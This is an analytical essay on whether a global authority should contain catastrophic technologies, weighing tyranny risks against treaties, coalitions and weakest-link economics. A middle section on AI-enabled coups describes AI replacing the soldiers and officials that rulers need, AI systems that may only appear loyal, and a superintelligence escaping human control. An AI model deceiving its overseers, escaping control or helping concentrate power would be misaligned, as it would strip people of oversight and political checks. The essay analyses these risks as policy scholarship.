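The number of countries matters far more than the genetics. Going from the fourth row to the fifth multiplies the risk by 250. The figures also imply that Caplan gives the world at most a one-in-five chance of ending up with a single government, since a higher chance multiplied by 25 per cent would exceed his total of 5 per cent.

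He doesn't derive the numbers, and he calls the exercise guesswork. An economist's reason for giving numbers anyway is that a stated probability is easier to argue with than the word "serious". In an Econlib post the same year, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over this scenario, and that anyone the chapter made afraid for their own future was taking him too seriously. That is consistent with his estimate, since a 5 per cent risk spread over a thousand years is small for anyone now alive.

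The evidence behind the numbers is thin. There have been only a few totalitarian regimes, and Caplan says the Soviet bloc collapses were so closely connected that they are basically one data point. The cases he doesn't analyse in detail also raise problems for his argument. North Korea has had a far richer and freer neighbour for decades, and its ruling family has passed power from father to son twice without liberalizing, so an outside world does not reliably bring such a regime down. The same case suggests that a regime can solve the succession problem by passing power within a family, without advanced technology. In Cambodia, an outside force ended the Khmer Rouge regime in 1979, as Caplan's theory would predict, but that force was the army of communist Vietnam, and a free society had little to do with it.

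In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers organization 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower than 5 per cent, because most long-lasting tyrannies would not be perpetual. But Caplan's estimate was for a tyranny lasting a thousand years or more, so the two disagree less than it seems. 80,000 Hours also thinks more global unity could help with catastrophic risks, but isn't sure how to weigh this against the danger of tyranny.

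Caplan's figure may also be too low as an estimate of lasting tyranny, because it covers only the totalitarian kind. He notes that ordinary authoritarian governments, which want obedience but don't try to remake anyone, have been quite durable even with free neighbours. They can let people see the outside world because life at home is tolerable enough. An authoritarian world government would be oppressive and perhaps very hard to remove even without brain scans.

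### Kant's universal monarchy

The fear of a single world power is much older than totalitarianism. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that independent states, though always liable to fight, are better than one power that absorbs the rest and becomes a universal monarchy. He reasoned that laws lose force as the territory they cover grows, resulting in a "soulless despotism" that destroys whatever good there was and then collapses into anarchy. Kant thought that differences of language and religion helped to prevent this by keeping peoples apart. These differences also cause hatred and wars, but he hoped that as civilization advanced, peoples would reach a peace based on lively competition rather than everyone's exhaustion.

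Kant thought a global despotism would fall apart because it would be too big to govern, while Caplan fears one that would last because nothing would exist outside it. When Kant was writing, an order from the capital travelled no faster than a horse or a ship. Telecommunications and automated monitoring have since made governing at a distance much easier, so a modern universal monarchy might not collapse as he predicted, which would be worse for the people living under it.

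Kant was also less hostile to world government than people who quote him on the graveyard of freedom often suggest. In the same essay, he says that the only reasonable way for states to leave lawlessness is to accept public laws, as individuals do, and form a growing state of nations that would eventually include everyone. Because states reject this in practice, he settles for an alliance to prevent war, though he admits it could fail at any time. In *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld discusses his worry about despotism as a problem for a state of states established by coercion, which differs from a federation that its members join freely.

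On this reading, Kant's argument counts more against Bostrom, who would accept a single dominant superpower as a way to stabilize the world, than against someone who wants a voluntary federation. But a voluntary federation would not remove the danger from a single permissive state. If 194 states joined freely and the last refused, the members would have to coerce it or live with the danger. So even if a federation built to contain this kind of weapon began by consent, it could not promise to rely on consent alone.

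### Nowhere else to go

In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the legal scholar Ilya Somin opposes world government because he wants people to be able to leave. Opponents of world government are often nationalists, but Somin favours free trade and nearly open borders for the same reason. A single voter almost never changes an election, while a migrant chooses which government to live under and so has good reason to learn about the alternatives. Under a world government, people could still vote against bad rulers as long as it stayed democratic, but they could not move out of its territory.

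Voters would also know less about what they were voting on. Since one vote hardly ever changes the result, most people sensibly spend little time studying politics, and many Americans can't name the three branches of their own federal government. Somin doubts that Americans would understand the problems of Africans or Chinese any better, or that Africans or Chinese would understand American problems. A demagogue could exploit that ignorance, as demagogues have done in single countries.

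Somin doesn't trust a federal constitution to prevent this, because the central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, especially during crises. That is a fair warning about an authority whose job is to respond to emergencies. However, none of those three federations has become a dictatorship, so his examples don't show that growing central power leads to tyranny. His evidence about the electorate is stronger. Most of the world's people have never lived in a stable democracy, or have done so only briefly, and he thinks the average level of political development is closer to that of Germany in 1933 than to that of the United States today.

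He miscalculates the danger in a way that weakens his own case. He says that if a democratic world government had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, the chance over a century would be 37 per cent. The correct figure is 63 per cent, because 37 per cent is the chance that it would survive the century as a democracy (0.99^100 is about 0.37). The 1 per cent is only an illustration, though, and he guesses that the probability of outright totalitarianism within a century or two of founding a world government is far below 50 per cent.

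Some of these objections are weaker if the authority governs a single technology. People could still emigrate to escape high taxes or a bad school system, and a world government might even make moving easier, as Somin admits, by removing national barriers to migration. But nobody could move to escape the authority's own rules, because its purpose would be to enforce them everywhere. A permissive state that supporters of the controls see as a dangerous gap in enforcement is also the last refuge for people the controls oppress. And if controlling the technology required constant surveillance of everyone, the authority's rules would reach into most of private life.

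Bostrom concedes a good deal of this. He writes that global governance could create a world order with a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or a special interest group captured a world government, political progress might end, because the rulers might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way. Caplan's argument also depends on this missing comparison, though he thinks it would have changed the rulers' minds rather than shown everyone that there was an alternative. Bostrom adds that stronger surveillance could help despots put down rebellions, and that people who know they are always on the record may become timid and conventional. A remote world institution could also drift away from the public interest without anyone capturing it.

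### Who acts for humanity

Even if the authority never became totalitarian, someone would still decide what counts as a threat to humanity and what everyone must do about it. Hobson and Corry ask who that would be. They worry about the exceptional measures that Sears's "existential security" could justify, and they draw on the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who held that the sovereign is whoever can decide that such an exception exists. If "humanity" replaces the nation as the thing to protect, whoever speaks for humanity gains that power over everyone.

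Hobson and Corry expect that this authority would be a "global security elite" working within the existing hierarchy of states. Colonial powers used to exclude the people they called savages from humanity, and liberal states have justified wars as a defence of human life. Hobson and Corry also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which is a condition that makes some future harm possible, such as a technology that anyone could misuse at any time. An emergency against a threat can end when the threat does, but risks never run out, so emergency powers against them could last indefinitely and spread to more and more of life.

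Hobson and Corry argue from concepts and historical precedent. They don't estimate how likely such an abuse is or say who should act if the danger is real. Ćirković thinks they partly misunderstand Bostrom, whose proposed measures increase the potential for tyranny only in proportion to the threat. But that holds only if somebody measures the threat honestly, and the people who measure it may be the ones who gain power if it is judged to be large. The objection also applies to a coalition of rich states or a single superpower. Either could act in humanity's name just as easily as a global authority, and the countries it coerced would have no say in its decisions.

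### The Ye Wenjie effect

Ćirković suggests that tyranny could make the world less safe, whereas the objections so far have treated it as a harm that comes with greater safety. His example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist, watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. The authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade, and later the military recruits her for a secret radio base. An alien civilization sends a message warning humans not to reply, but she replies and invites the aliens to invade. She then commits several murders to keep the secret.

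Ćirković's "Ye Wenjie effect" is the hypothesis that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. Some people adopt the regime's contempt for life, and others become so disgusted with the world that they lose all empathy. If so, surveillance could create a vicious circle. Governments introduce it to catch the residual, it slowly becomes oppressive, the oppression creates more people who want to destroy everything, and governments respond with more surveillance.

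Ćirković offers no data on real attackers, and a novel can't supply any. Even in the novel, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism. Aum Shinrikyo, the real group that probably came closest to fitting Bostrom's description, formed in democratic Japan. These examples are consistent with Ćirković's claim that a significant fraction of attackers come from totalitarianism, but nobody knows how large that fraction is.

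How much this effect would matter depends on the weapon and the police. Suppose that eight thousand people would each make one attempt to release a pathogen that could kill billions, and that the police miss only one attempt in a million. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.8 per cent. If oppression doubled the number of people trying, the chance would rise to about 1.6 per cent. The added risk is real, but the world would still be far safer than with no effective policing. Surveillance would defeat its purpose only if oppression created attackers faster than surveillance stopped them, which seems more likely with clumsy, brutal policing than with the nearly perfect kind that Bostrom describes. Ćirković allows in a footnote that the world might be unlucky enough to need something like the Panopticon, but he wants people to try less dangerous remedies first.

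### Ruling without soldiers or officials

In 2008, Caplan looked to genetics and brain research for technologies that could make a tyranny stable. Since 2025, researchers have paid more attention to artificial intelligence, because it might remove a check on rulers that Caplan said little about. Every ruler so far has needed other people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that a government can't antagonize its police and army too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. (Einstein's plan for a world army that served away from home would have weakened this check, since its soldiers would have been policing strangers.) As a last resort, the wider public can protest or revolt. AI could weaken both checks. Autonomous weapons have no relatives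 among the people they're used against, and a government with good enough surveillance might predict unrest and stop it before it created any pressure.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, apply the same point to seizing power. They note in a summary of the report that even dictators today need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could replace many of these people. Davidson and his colleagues think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to try a coup, and that one could succeed even in an established democracy. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their most advanced systems internally, likewise says that traditional coups need many conspirators, whereas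 a small group might carry one out using AI. It also describes a slower route, in which a government comes to depend on a company's AI for critical strategic operations and loses power without anyone having planned it.

These arguments concern what AI might make possible, since nobody has yet carried out such a coup. But a regime can become more repressive with less advanced systems, and they needn't be especially accurate. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across different kinds of government and finds that the features which support authoritarianism, such as centralized data, weak oversight and the merging of civilian with military systems, appear in democracies as well as dictatorships. A global authority that inherited national monitoring systems might inherit these features too.

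If Caplan is right about succession, automation would help a tyranny by reducing the number of people whose loyalty matters. A ruler who needs only a few dozen officials has fewer secret sceptics to worry about than one who needs a party of millions. But the ruler would still die eventually. Unless the machines kept following the dead ruler's instructions, a successor would take control of them and might reform the regime, as Gorbachev did.

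*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes the opposite view, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. The technology spreads easily, and a government can't threaten a machine or make it confess. AI systems may also develop in ways that the regime can't predict or align with its values, so they may only appear loyal. Automation also puts people out of work and makes them resentful. This last point is the weakest, since resentful people endanger a government mainly when its soldiers might side with them, and AI could replace the soldiers. The point about control is stronger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which expects that AI could make non-democratic regimes more stable, notes a related weakness. A successful cyber-attack on an automated army may give the attacker control of it rather than just disable it. A world government with a single automated army could therefore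 be overthrown by one intruder, who might be no better.

### Tyranny without a world government

All the totalitarian regimes that Caplan describes arose in a world of many sovereign states. Independence didn't protect Soviet, German or Chinese citizens from their own governments, and it gave Stalin and Mao legal cover against outside interference. Caplan claims only that having many states limits how long tyranny lasts and how far it spreads, and a tyranny within those limits can still kill tens of millions. AI could weaken even those limits if it let a national dictator rule without the people whose cooperation dictators now need.

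The world could end up with a global authority even if it refuses to build one. In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Under the present order, a country that made a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could use it to subdue everyone else, and nobody could stop it. Caplan replied that modern communications would make it very hard to keep a monopoly on such a breakthrough long enough to do this. He thinks a world government will come about democratically or not at all, and that the danger is what it turns into afterwards.

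That reply looks weaker than it did in 2008. When economies grow at a steady percentage rate, a country that is one year ahead of another stays ahead by the same percentage. If AI makes the growth rate rise, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers possible, a one-year lead becomes a growing percentage advantage, even though both countries are on the same path. The leader might then not need to keep its discovery secret for long.

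The destructive technology could also bring tyranny by itself, as it does even in the optimistic version of Bostrom's "easy nukes" story. Frightened citizens would probably demand harsh measures, and each state could impose them without a global authority. Caplan's own theory suggests that these regimes could last, because he thinks totalitarianism would also be more stable in a world divided among a few totalitarian states, like the three in Orwell's *1984*, where officials who looked abroad would see only more of the same. He hopes that one state in such a world might break away or liberalize and make the others look bad. But if the weapon were still easy to make, the other states would see a country that relaxed its controls as a mortal danger and have a strong reason to invade it.

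## The case for treaties and coalitions instead of a global authority

Other countries can change how a permissive state behaves without invading or governing it. Few governments want their citizens to be able to start a pandemic. Some would still fail to prevent it because they lacked money or trained inspectors, or because they didn't want to put their companies at a disadvantage by regulating them when other countries didn't regulate theirs. Supporters of treaties and coalitions think help and outside pressure could deal with most of these cases without a global authority.

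### What a treaty can do without a ruler

The simplest tool is a declaration, in which each state lists the laboratories, factories or machines it has so that other states can check. If inspectors later find an unlisted plant, they have evidence of cheating even if the state claims the plant is harmless.

Inspections matter because many governments would accept a limit if they could be sure their rivals had accepted it too. Much of the work can be done without inspectors on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks civilian nuclear sites, uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025).

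Supplier states can also control a chokepoint without the buyer's consent. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced AI chips, so a few governments can decide which countries get the machines. Members can pay for laboratories, training and equipment in states that are willing but poor.

The last tool is a penalty, and it matters a great deal who imposes it. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Scott Barrett (2008) examines the penalty in the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty. A country that exceeded its emissions limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the next period's limit needed that country's approval, so it could hold out for a limit generous enough to offset the penalty.

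The World Trade Organization lets the injured party retaliate. When the United States put tariffs on foreign steel in 2002, the European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, which was likely to be closely fought in the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect, and no authority above the two sides had to force him.

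### Enforcement and coordination

Some agreements need enforcement because each country does best by leaving the work to others. Cutting greenhouse gases is the usual example, since a country pays the whole cost of its own cuts and gets only a small share of the benefit. Other agreements need only coordination, because each country is glad to do its part once enough others do theirs. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) gives the example of a design standard for oil tankers. Coastal states had good reason to keep substandard tankers out of their ports, and a tanker that can't enter most ports is of little use.

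A dangerous technology could present either problem, depending on the state. A government that fears the weapon gains little from its own controls if a neighbour has none, but a great deal if every other state has them. A treaty among such governments mainly has to assure each one that the others are doing their part. But a government that rejects surveillance on principle, or wants the weapon for its own army, may prefer to stay out even if everyone else joins, so it needs a stronger inducement.

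Treaties are much better at coordination than at enforcement. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2012), Barrett shows that the threat of a catastrophe can turn climate policy into a coordination problem, if countries know where the danger point is and avoiding it is worth the cost. No country then wants to fall short, because its shortfall could trigger the catastrophe. If countries are unsure where the danger point is, each is tempted to do slightly less, and cooperation tends to collapse. The same could happen with a destructive technology, because nobody would know in advance how lax controls could be before they led to catastrophe.

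### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by phasing out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals. A country that stayed out could have gone on making CFCs and sold them, or refrigerators containing them, to everyone else. The treaty prevented this by banning such trade between members and non-members. UNEP's text of *Article 4* required members to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members as of 1 January 1990 and to stop exporting to them as of 1 January 1993. Members also had to discourage exports of the technology for making CFCs, and to give no new subsidies or credits for exporting plants that would help a non-member produce them. A non-member that could show it was following the rules was eligible for an exemption, so a country could avoid the trade ban without joining the treaty.

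As more countries joined, the market outside shrank and the reason to join grew stronger. According to Barrett, members never had to impose the ban. The threat was believable because members also wanted to keep CFC production from moving to non-members, and the ban would have done that.

Poorer countries also needed a positive reason to join. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* recounts that India at first refused. In 1990 the members set up a fund to cover developing countries' compliance costs, and rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into it by July 2007. Developing countries also started with easier limits but eventually had to reach the same end point as everyone else.

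Conditions for the Montreal Protocol were unusually good because ozone loss harms every country, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell the replacements. Even so, members dropped a planned ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, because experts found it was not feasible.

Banning trade in a weapon would do little if people can make it from common supplies, so members would have to restrict ordinary trade instead. Barrett warns that the target may retaliate, and that more severe penalties are usually less believable because they also hurt the countries that impose them.

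### A tipping example

Suppose, for illustration, that a state saves 12 units a year by staying out of a treaty, because it doesn't have to monitor its laboratories. Each member restricts trade with outsiders, so an outsider loses 0.2 units a year per member. With 30 members, the state loses 6 units by staying out but saves 12, so it stays out. With 60 members, the loss equals the saving. With more than 60, the state does better by joining, and each new member increases the loss for states that remain outside.

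This assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg think they probably would, because a country facing tariffs does better by imposing its own. If outsiders retaliate, a state that joins loses trade with every state still outside. With 195 states and a cost of 0.2 for each damaged trading relationship, the tipping point rises from 60 members to 127.

| Other states that have joined | Net gain from joining, no retaliation | Net gain from joining, with retaliation |
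|---|---|---|
| 30 | −6 | −38.8 |
| 60 | 0 | −26.8 |
| 100 | +8 | −10.8 |
| 127 | +13.4 | 0 |
| 194 | +26.8 | +26.8 |

In the model, retaliation always puts the tipping point above half of the other countries. A cautious government that can't predict what the rest will do should therefore stay out, even though everyone would be better off inside. The usual solution is a clause under which the treaty takes effect only when enough states have ratified it, which in this example could be 128. A state that signs early then risks nothing, because it has no obligations until there are enough members to make joining worthwhile.

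Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with groups of five students at two German universities. A group could keep trade separate from contributions to a shared good, or link the two so that people who didn't contribute lost trade. In one version, a single vote was enough to link them. In another, the link took effect only if the votes reached the tipping point, and everyone who had voted for it then had to contribute.

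When the gains from trade were low, all 20 groups in the single-vote version tried the link, but fewer than half cooperated. Under the threshold rule, only three-quarters of the groups tried it, but those groups succeeded. When the gains from trade were high, cooperation was easier, and 15 of the 19 groups that tried the link on a single vote succeeded. Real states differ from one another far more than five students with identical payoffs do, so these results support the threshold clause better than any particular number of members.

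### Resolution 1540

Most arms treaties limit what governments may own. Security Council Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in April 2004, instead requires every state to pass and enforce laws against non-state actors making, acquiring, moving or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also track and guard the materials involved, and control their borders and exports.

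The Council acted under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, so the resolution bound all members immediately, including those that had never joined the relevant treaties. Members did not have to ratify it, and it has no withdrawal clause. In these respects the resolution is closer to world legislation than to a treaty, but it leaves the policing to national governments.

The resolution's enforcement is weak. A committee of the Council collects reports from states and matches states that need help with states that offer it, but it can't inspect a laboratory or punish a government. The resolution requires "appropriate effective" laws without defining them, so a state can pass a statute, report it, and never prosecute anyone. The Council could in principle impose sanctions on a state that ignored its obligations, but any of the five permanent members could veto them. India and some other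 states also objected that a body of fifteen members should not make laws for every state.

Even so, the resolution shows that states can accept a worldwide duty to control individuals without creating a world police force. A treaty on a new technology could add what the resolution lacks, such as minimum standards, inspections and money.

### Mutual restraint

Daniel Deudney gives this approach a basis in political theory. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that scholars of international relations wrongly treat anarchy and hierarchy as the only options. He calls the alternative "negarchy", an order in which the members restrain one another and nobody rules. States in such an order limit their own power in ways the others can see. For nuclear weapons, that might mean dismantling some and keeping the rest in a condition that rules out a sudden attack. States wouldn't hand the weapons to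 a central body, because that body would then be the most dangerous actor.

Deudney's historical model is the United States between 1787 and the Civil War. The states kept their own militias, the federal government had only a small standing army, and each level could check the other. He considers this a kind of political system distinct from both a unified state and an alliance.

This answers part of Caplan's objection to a world government. A would-be tyrant has no central authority to capture, and people in one country can still compare their lives with those of people in another. However, the American version ended when eleven states tried to leave and the others fought to keep them in. Mutual restraint also works best on things that rivals can watch, such as missiles and armies. A government can show that it has dismantled a missile much more easily than it can show that none of its citizens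 is growing a pathogen at home. Each state would still have to police its own people, and the others would want proof that it was doing so.

### Enforcement by a coalition or a dominant power

A coalition or a powerful state can also act without waiting for a treaty. For example, an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been using American-designed chips in other countries' data centres without importing them. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

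The United States didn't need China's consent, a conference or treaty ratifications to restrict China's access to chips. A government that controls a chokepoint can act as quickly as it can write a regulation. But the rule restricts Chinese companies and not American ones, so China has no reason to see it as protection for humanity. It also gives China a stronger reason to develop its own chips, which would eventually weaken the chokepoint.

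Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a harsher kind of enforcement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain lasting dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres if milder methods failed. The threat is supposed to stop any state from trying. They think major powers are already close to this situation, and they want to make it more stable by having governments spell out in advance how they would escalate. To keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, they propose keeping track of AI chips and guarding the files that contain trained models.

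Deterrence of this kind could work between a few powers with large, visible data centres. It would be much less effective against a weapon that somebody can make in one room, because there would be nothing obvious to bomb. A government could threaten the state where the room is, but that state may not know about the weapon either.

Acting quickly also reduces legitimacy. Barrett asks who should decide what a country ought to do and how severely others may punish it. When Britain had the Security Council debate climate change in 2007, many countries without a seat were angry, even though the Council passed no resolution. A government that thinks the rules serve somebody else's interests will be slower to report a laboratory accident or let inspectors in, and enforcers need this local cooperation when individuals can use the technology. They may be good at stopping a hostile weapons programme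 but struggle to get 190 police forces to watch the right people.

### A proposed treaty on superintelligence

One of the most detailed recent proposals combines a treaty with a dominant coalition. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to halt work on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every cognitive task, until it can be made safe. They mainly fear that such a system would escape human control. They believe that one project in one country could endanger everybody, so they face the same difficulty as anyone trying to contain a widely accessible weapon.

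Their draft limits the total arithmetic used to train an AI, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It measures computing hardware against Nvidia's H100 chip. The main provisions, some of them as given in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), are these:

| Activity or event | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
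| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in one place | Only in monitored facilities |
| Short-notice inspection of a suspected site | Access within 24 hours, at most 20 a year in each country |
| Formal question about a suspected breach | Explanation within five days |

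The limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the forbidden amount of training, and sixteen H100 chips cost only about $500,000 in 2025. The notes to a related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, describe many of its numbers as guesses that need further study.

A council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, with a technical body under it to track chips and monitor training. If the council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. In an emergency, or once other methods had failed, members could carry out limited cyber or military attacks on a facility developing superintelligence, even in a country that had not signed. The council would review afterwards whether an attack had been necessary and proportionate.

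The weak point is the council's voting rule, which requires unanimous approval for a short-notice inspection, so either founding member could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by having each founding member run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the technical body learns. That might be enough for them, but smaller countries would have to trust two superpowers to watch each other. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse some of these powers for authoritarian ends, though they think this danger would also be greater in an unregulated race.

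### Leaving, staying out and acting alone

A state can leave most treaties. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms and environmental agreements and found that they mainly set out how a dissatisfied state may withdraw. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice, though no state has yet given it. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, because the fastest large data centre took about that long to build. Members would then have time to respond if an outside state began to catch up. The MIRI draft would require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state would have to help the others ensure that it can't build a superintelligence after it leaves.

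Neither notice period would help much with a pathogen that people can make with ordinary equipment. A government could stop policing its laboratories on the day it left, or earlier without telling anyone. The other members' protection comes from what a government would lose by leaving, such as trade and aid, rather than from the length of the notice.

States could also write a treaty with no exit clause, which under international law they generally couldn't leave without the others' consent. But Finke warns that states are more likely to cheat if they feel they have given up too much sovereignty. A global authority wouldn't avoid this problem. Einstein admitted that his proposed ban on leaving such an authority might lead to civil war.

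Hold-outs that don't need the trade are harder to bring in. In the tipping example, a fairly isolated state might lose only 0.02 units per member instead of 0.2. Even if all 194 others joined, it would lose less than 4 units by staying out and still gain 12. Members could pay it the difference of about 8 units, or roughly 0.04 units each. Paying one state is cheap, but others may then threaten to leave unless they are paid too. Payment also won't persuade a government that objects on principle.

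In a post about hold-outs, MIRI replies that a coalition can succeed without every state if it controls the inputs the technology requires. Countries outside the agreement would get no new advanced chips, and their old ones would wear out. Members would have access to shared computing centres for approved uses. The post cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as precedents. But North Korea built its bomb anyway, and making a state's programme slower and more expensive may not be enough when that state might cause a catastrophe alone. If it isn't enough, supporters of treaties have to choose between accepting the risk and using force.

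The final objection is that treaties bind governments, but the threat comes from individuals. A global authority would face much the same problem, because it too would depend on local police. Suppliers can sometimes restrict individuals directly. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can refuse a suspicious customer, whatever his government's position.

This works only while there is a supplier to control. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train an AI of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit in their draft would have to fall to about five chips after one year and less than one after three. After four or five years, the limit would be the power of an ordinary home computer. They doubt that anyone could monitor every home computer, and think it would be wrong to try. They propose banning research that makes training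 more efficient, which would require governments to control what scientists study and publish.

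## Whether one permissive state really undoes the controls of the others

The case for a global authority treats safety as a weakest-link good, so that the state with the poorest controls decides how safe everyone is. Economists used to assume that the amount of any shared good was simply the sum of what people contributed to it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that there are other possibilities. If *q*₁ to *q*ₙ are the contributions of *n* states and *Q* is what they all get, his three rules are:

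- Sum: *Q* = *q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ. Each country's cuts in greenhouse gases add to the total.
- Minimum, or weakest-link: *Q* = min(*q*₁, …, *q*ₙ).
- Maximum, or best-shot: *Q* = max(*q*₁, …, *q*ₙ). If one country finds a cure for Ebola and shares it, the others don't need to find another.

The island with the dikes was Hirshleifer's own example of the minimum rule. He named it Anarchia because it has no government, according to *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011). Each citizen owns a wedge of land and decides how high to build the dike along one stretch of coast.

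Many goods fall somewhere between the sum and the minimum. Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, describes keeping foreign pests out of a region as a "weaker-link" good. Effort above the lowest level still helps, but it helps less and less the further it exceeds that level. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, cover all these cases with one formula:

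*Q* = (β₁*q*₁^ρ + … + βₙ*q*ₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The βs are weights, and ρ determines how much a small contribution lowers the result. With ρ = 1 and every weight equal to 1, the formula gives the sum of the contributions. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the smallest contribution, and values in between give weaker-link goods. The table applies the rules to three states, and its weaker-link row uses ρ = −1 and weights of one-third.

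| Rule | Efforts of 10, 10 and 1 | Careful states double theirs (20, 20, 1) | Careless state doubles its own (10, 10, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 21 | 41 | 22 |
| Maximum | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Weaker-link | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the weaker-link row, one extra unit of effort from the careless state does far more good than twenty from the careful states, but those twenty still help.

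### Which rule containment follows

The earlier calculation with 195 states follows the sum rule, although it resembles a weakest-link problem. When national risks are small and independent, the world's risk is roughly their total. The one permissive state added so much to that total because its own risk was a thousand times higher than any other state's, but it didn't cancel the reductions in risk that the other states had made.

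One permissive state can undo the controls of the others only if tighter controls in one place raise the risk somewhere else, an effect called displacement. Suppose that 50 states are permissive, that each has a 0.2 per cent chance per year of being where a catastrophic attack starts, and that the risk everywhere else is zero. The world's risk is then about 9.5 per cent a year. If 45 of these states adopt effective controls and the would-be attackers there give up, the risk falls to about 1 per cent. But if all the dangerous activity moves to the remaining five, each of them has about ten times as much as before, and the world's risk stays at about 9.5 per cent.

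| Share of the activity in the 45 reformed states that moves to the other five | World's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| A quarter | 3.2% |
| Half | 5.4% |
| Three-quarters | 7.5% |
| All | 9.5% |

If no dangerous activity moves to permissive states when others tighten their controls, containment follows the sum rule, and reform in 45 of 50 states removes about nine-tenths of the danger. Complete displacement makes containment follow the minimum rule, so reform in even 49 states achieves nothing until the last one joins. Between these extremes, containment behaves like a weaker-link good, where each reform does some good but the remaining permissive states matter more as others reform.

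The table assumes that an attacker who moves is no more likely to succeed than before. If moving doubled the chance of success, because the remaining five states were laxer than the others had been, displacement of one-half would eliminate the gain.

### What keeps attackers from moving

Nobody has measured how often controls on this kind of technology push attackers into other countries, but organized groups have gone abroad for such work. Al-Qaeda tried to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar while the Taliban ruled Afghanistan. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia and tested sarin there. Australia was not a permissive state, but the property was so isolated that the authorities didn't find out until later. Both groups had money and members they could send abroad. A lone attacker may find it much harder to move.

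If the weapon depends on a chokepoint, such as fissile material, suppliers can refuse to sell to anyone in the permissive state. Moving there doesn't give anyone the skill to make the weapon, either. Bostrom allows that a new technology might at first require trained biologists. They mostly work where the good laboratories are, and a country with lax policing may have few laboratories and unreliable electricity. An expert who left a good post to work alone there would also attract attention.

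Moving to a permissive state attracts attention, which is itself a protection. Someone who moves has to travel, send money and ship equipment, and the country they leave can watch for all of this even if it has no power in the country they go to. A person who already lives in the permissive state and buys ordinary supplies there is harder to notice.

Finally, Riedl and colleagues note that governments may protect their countries by restricting travel to and from countries with weak precautions. A virus might still arrive through a third country, but they consider this unlikely if careful countries have contact only with each other. That condition is severe, since they would have to cut off every country that kept its border with the permissive state open.

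### The attackers who are already there

Even if no attackers move there from stricter states, a permissive state has potential attackers of its own. If Bostrom's guess is right, a country of 50 million has about 50 of the world's 8,000. If every other state stops all of its own attackers, and one successful attack anywhere is enough for catastrophe, the remaining risk depends on how likely each of those 50 people is to succeed.

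| Each attacker's chance of success per year | World's yearly risk with 8,000 free to act | World's yearly risk with 50 free to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.8% | 0.005% |
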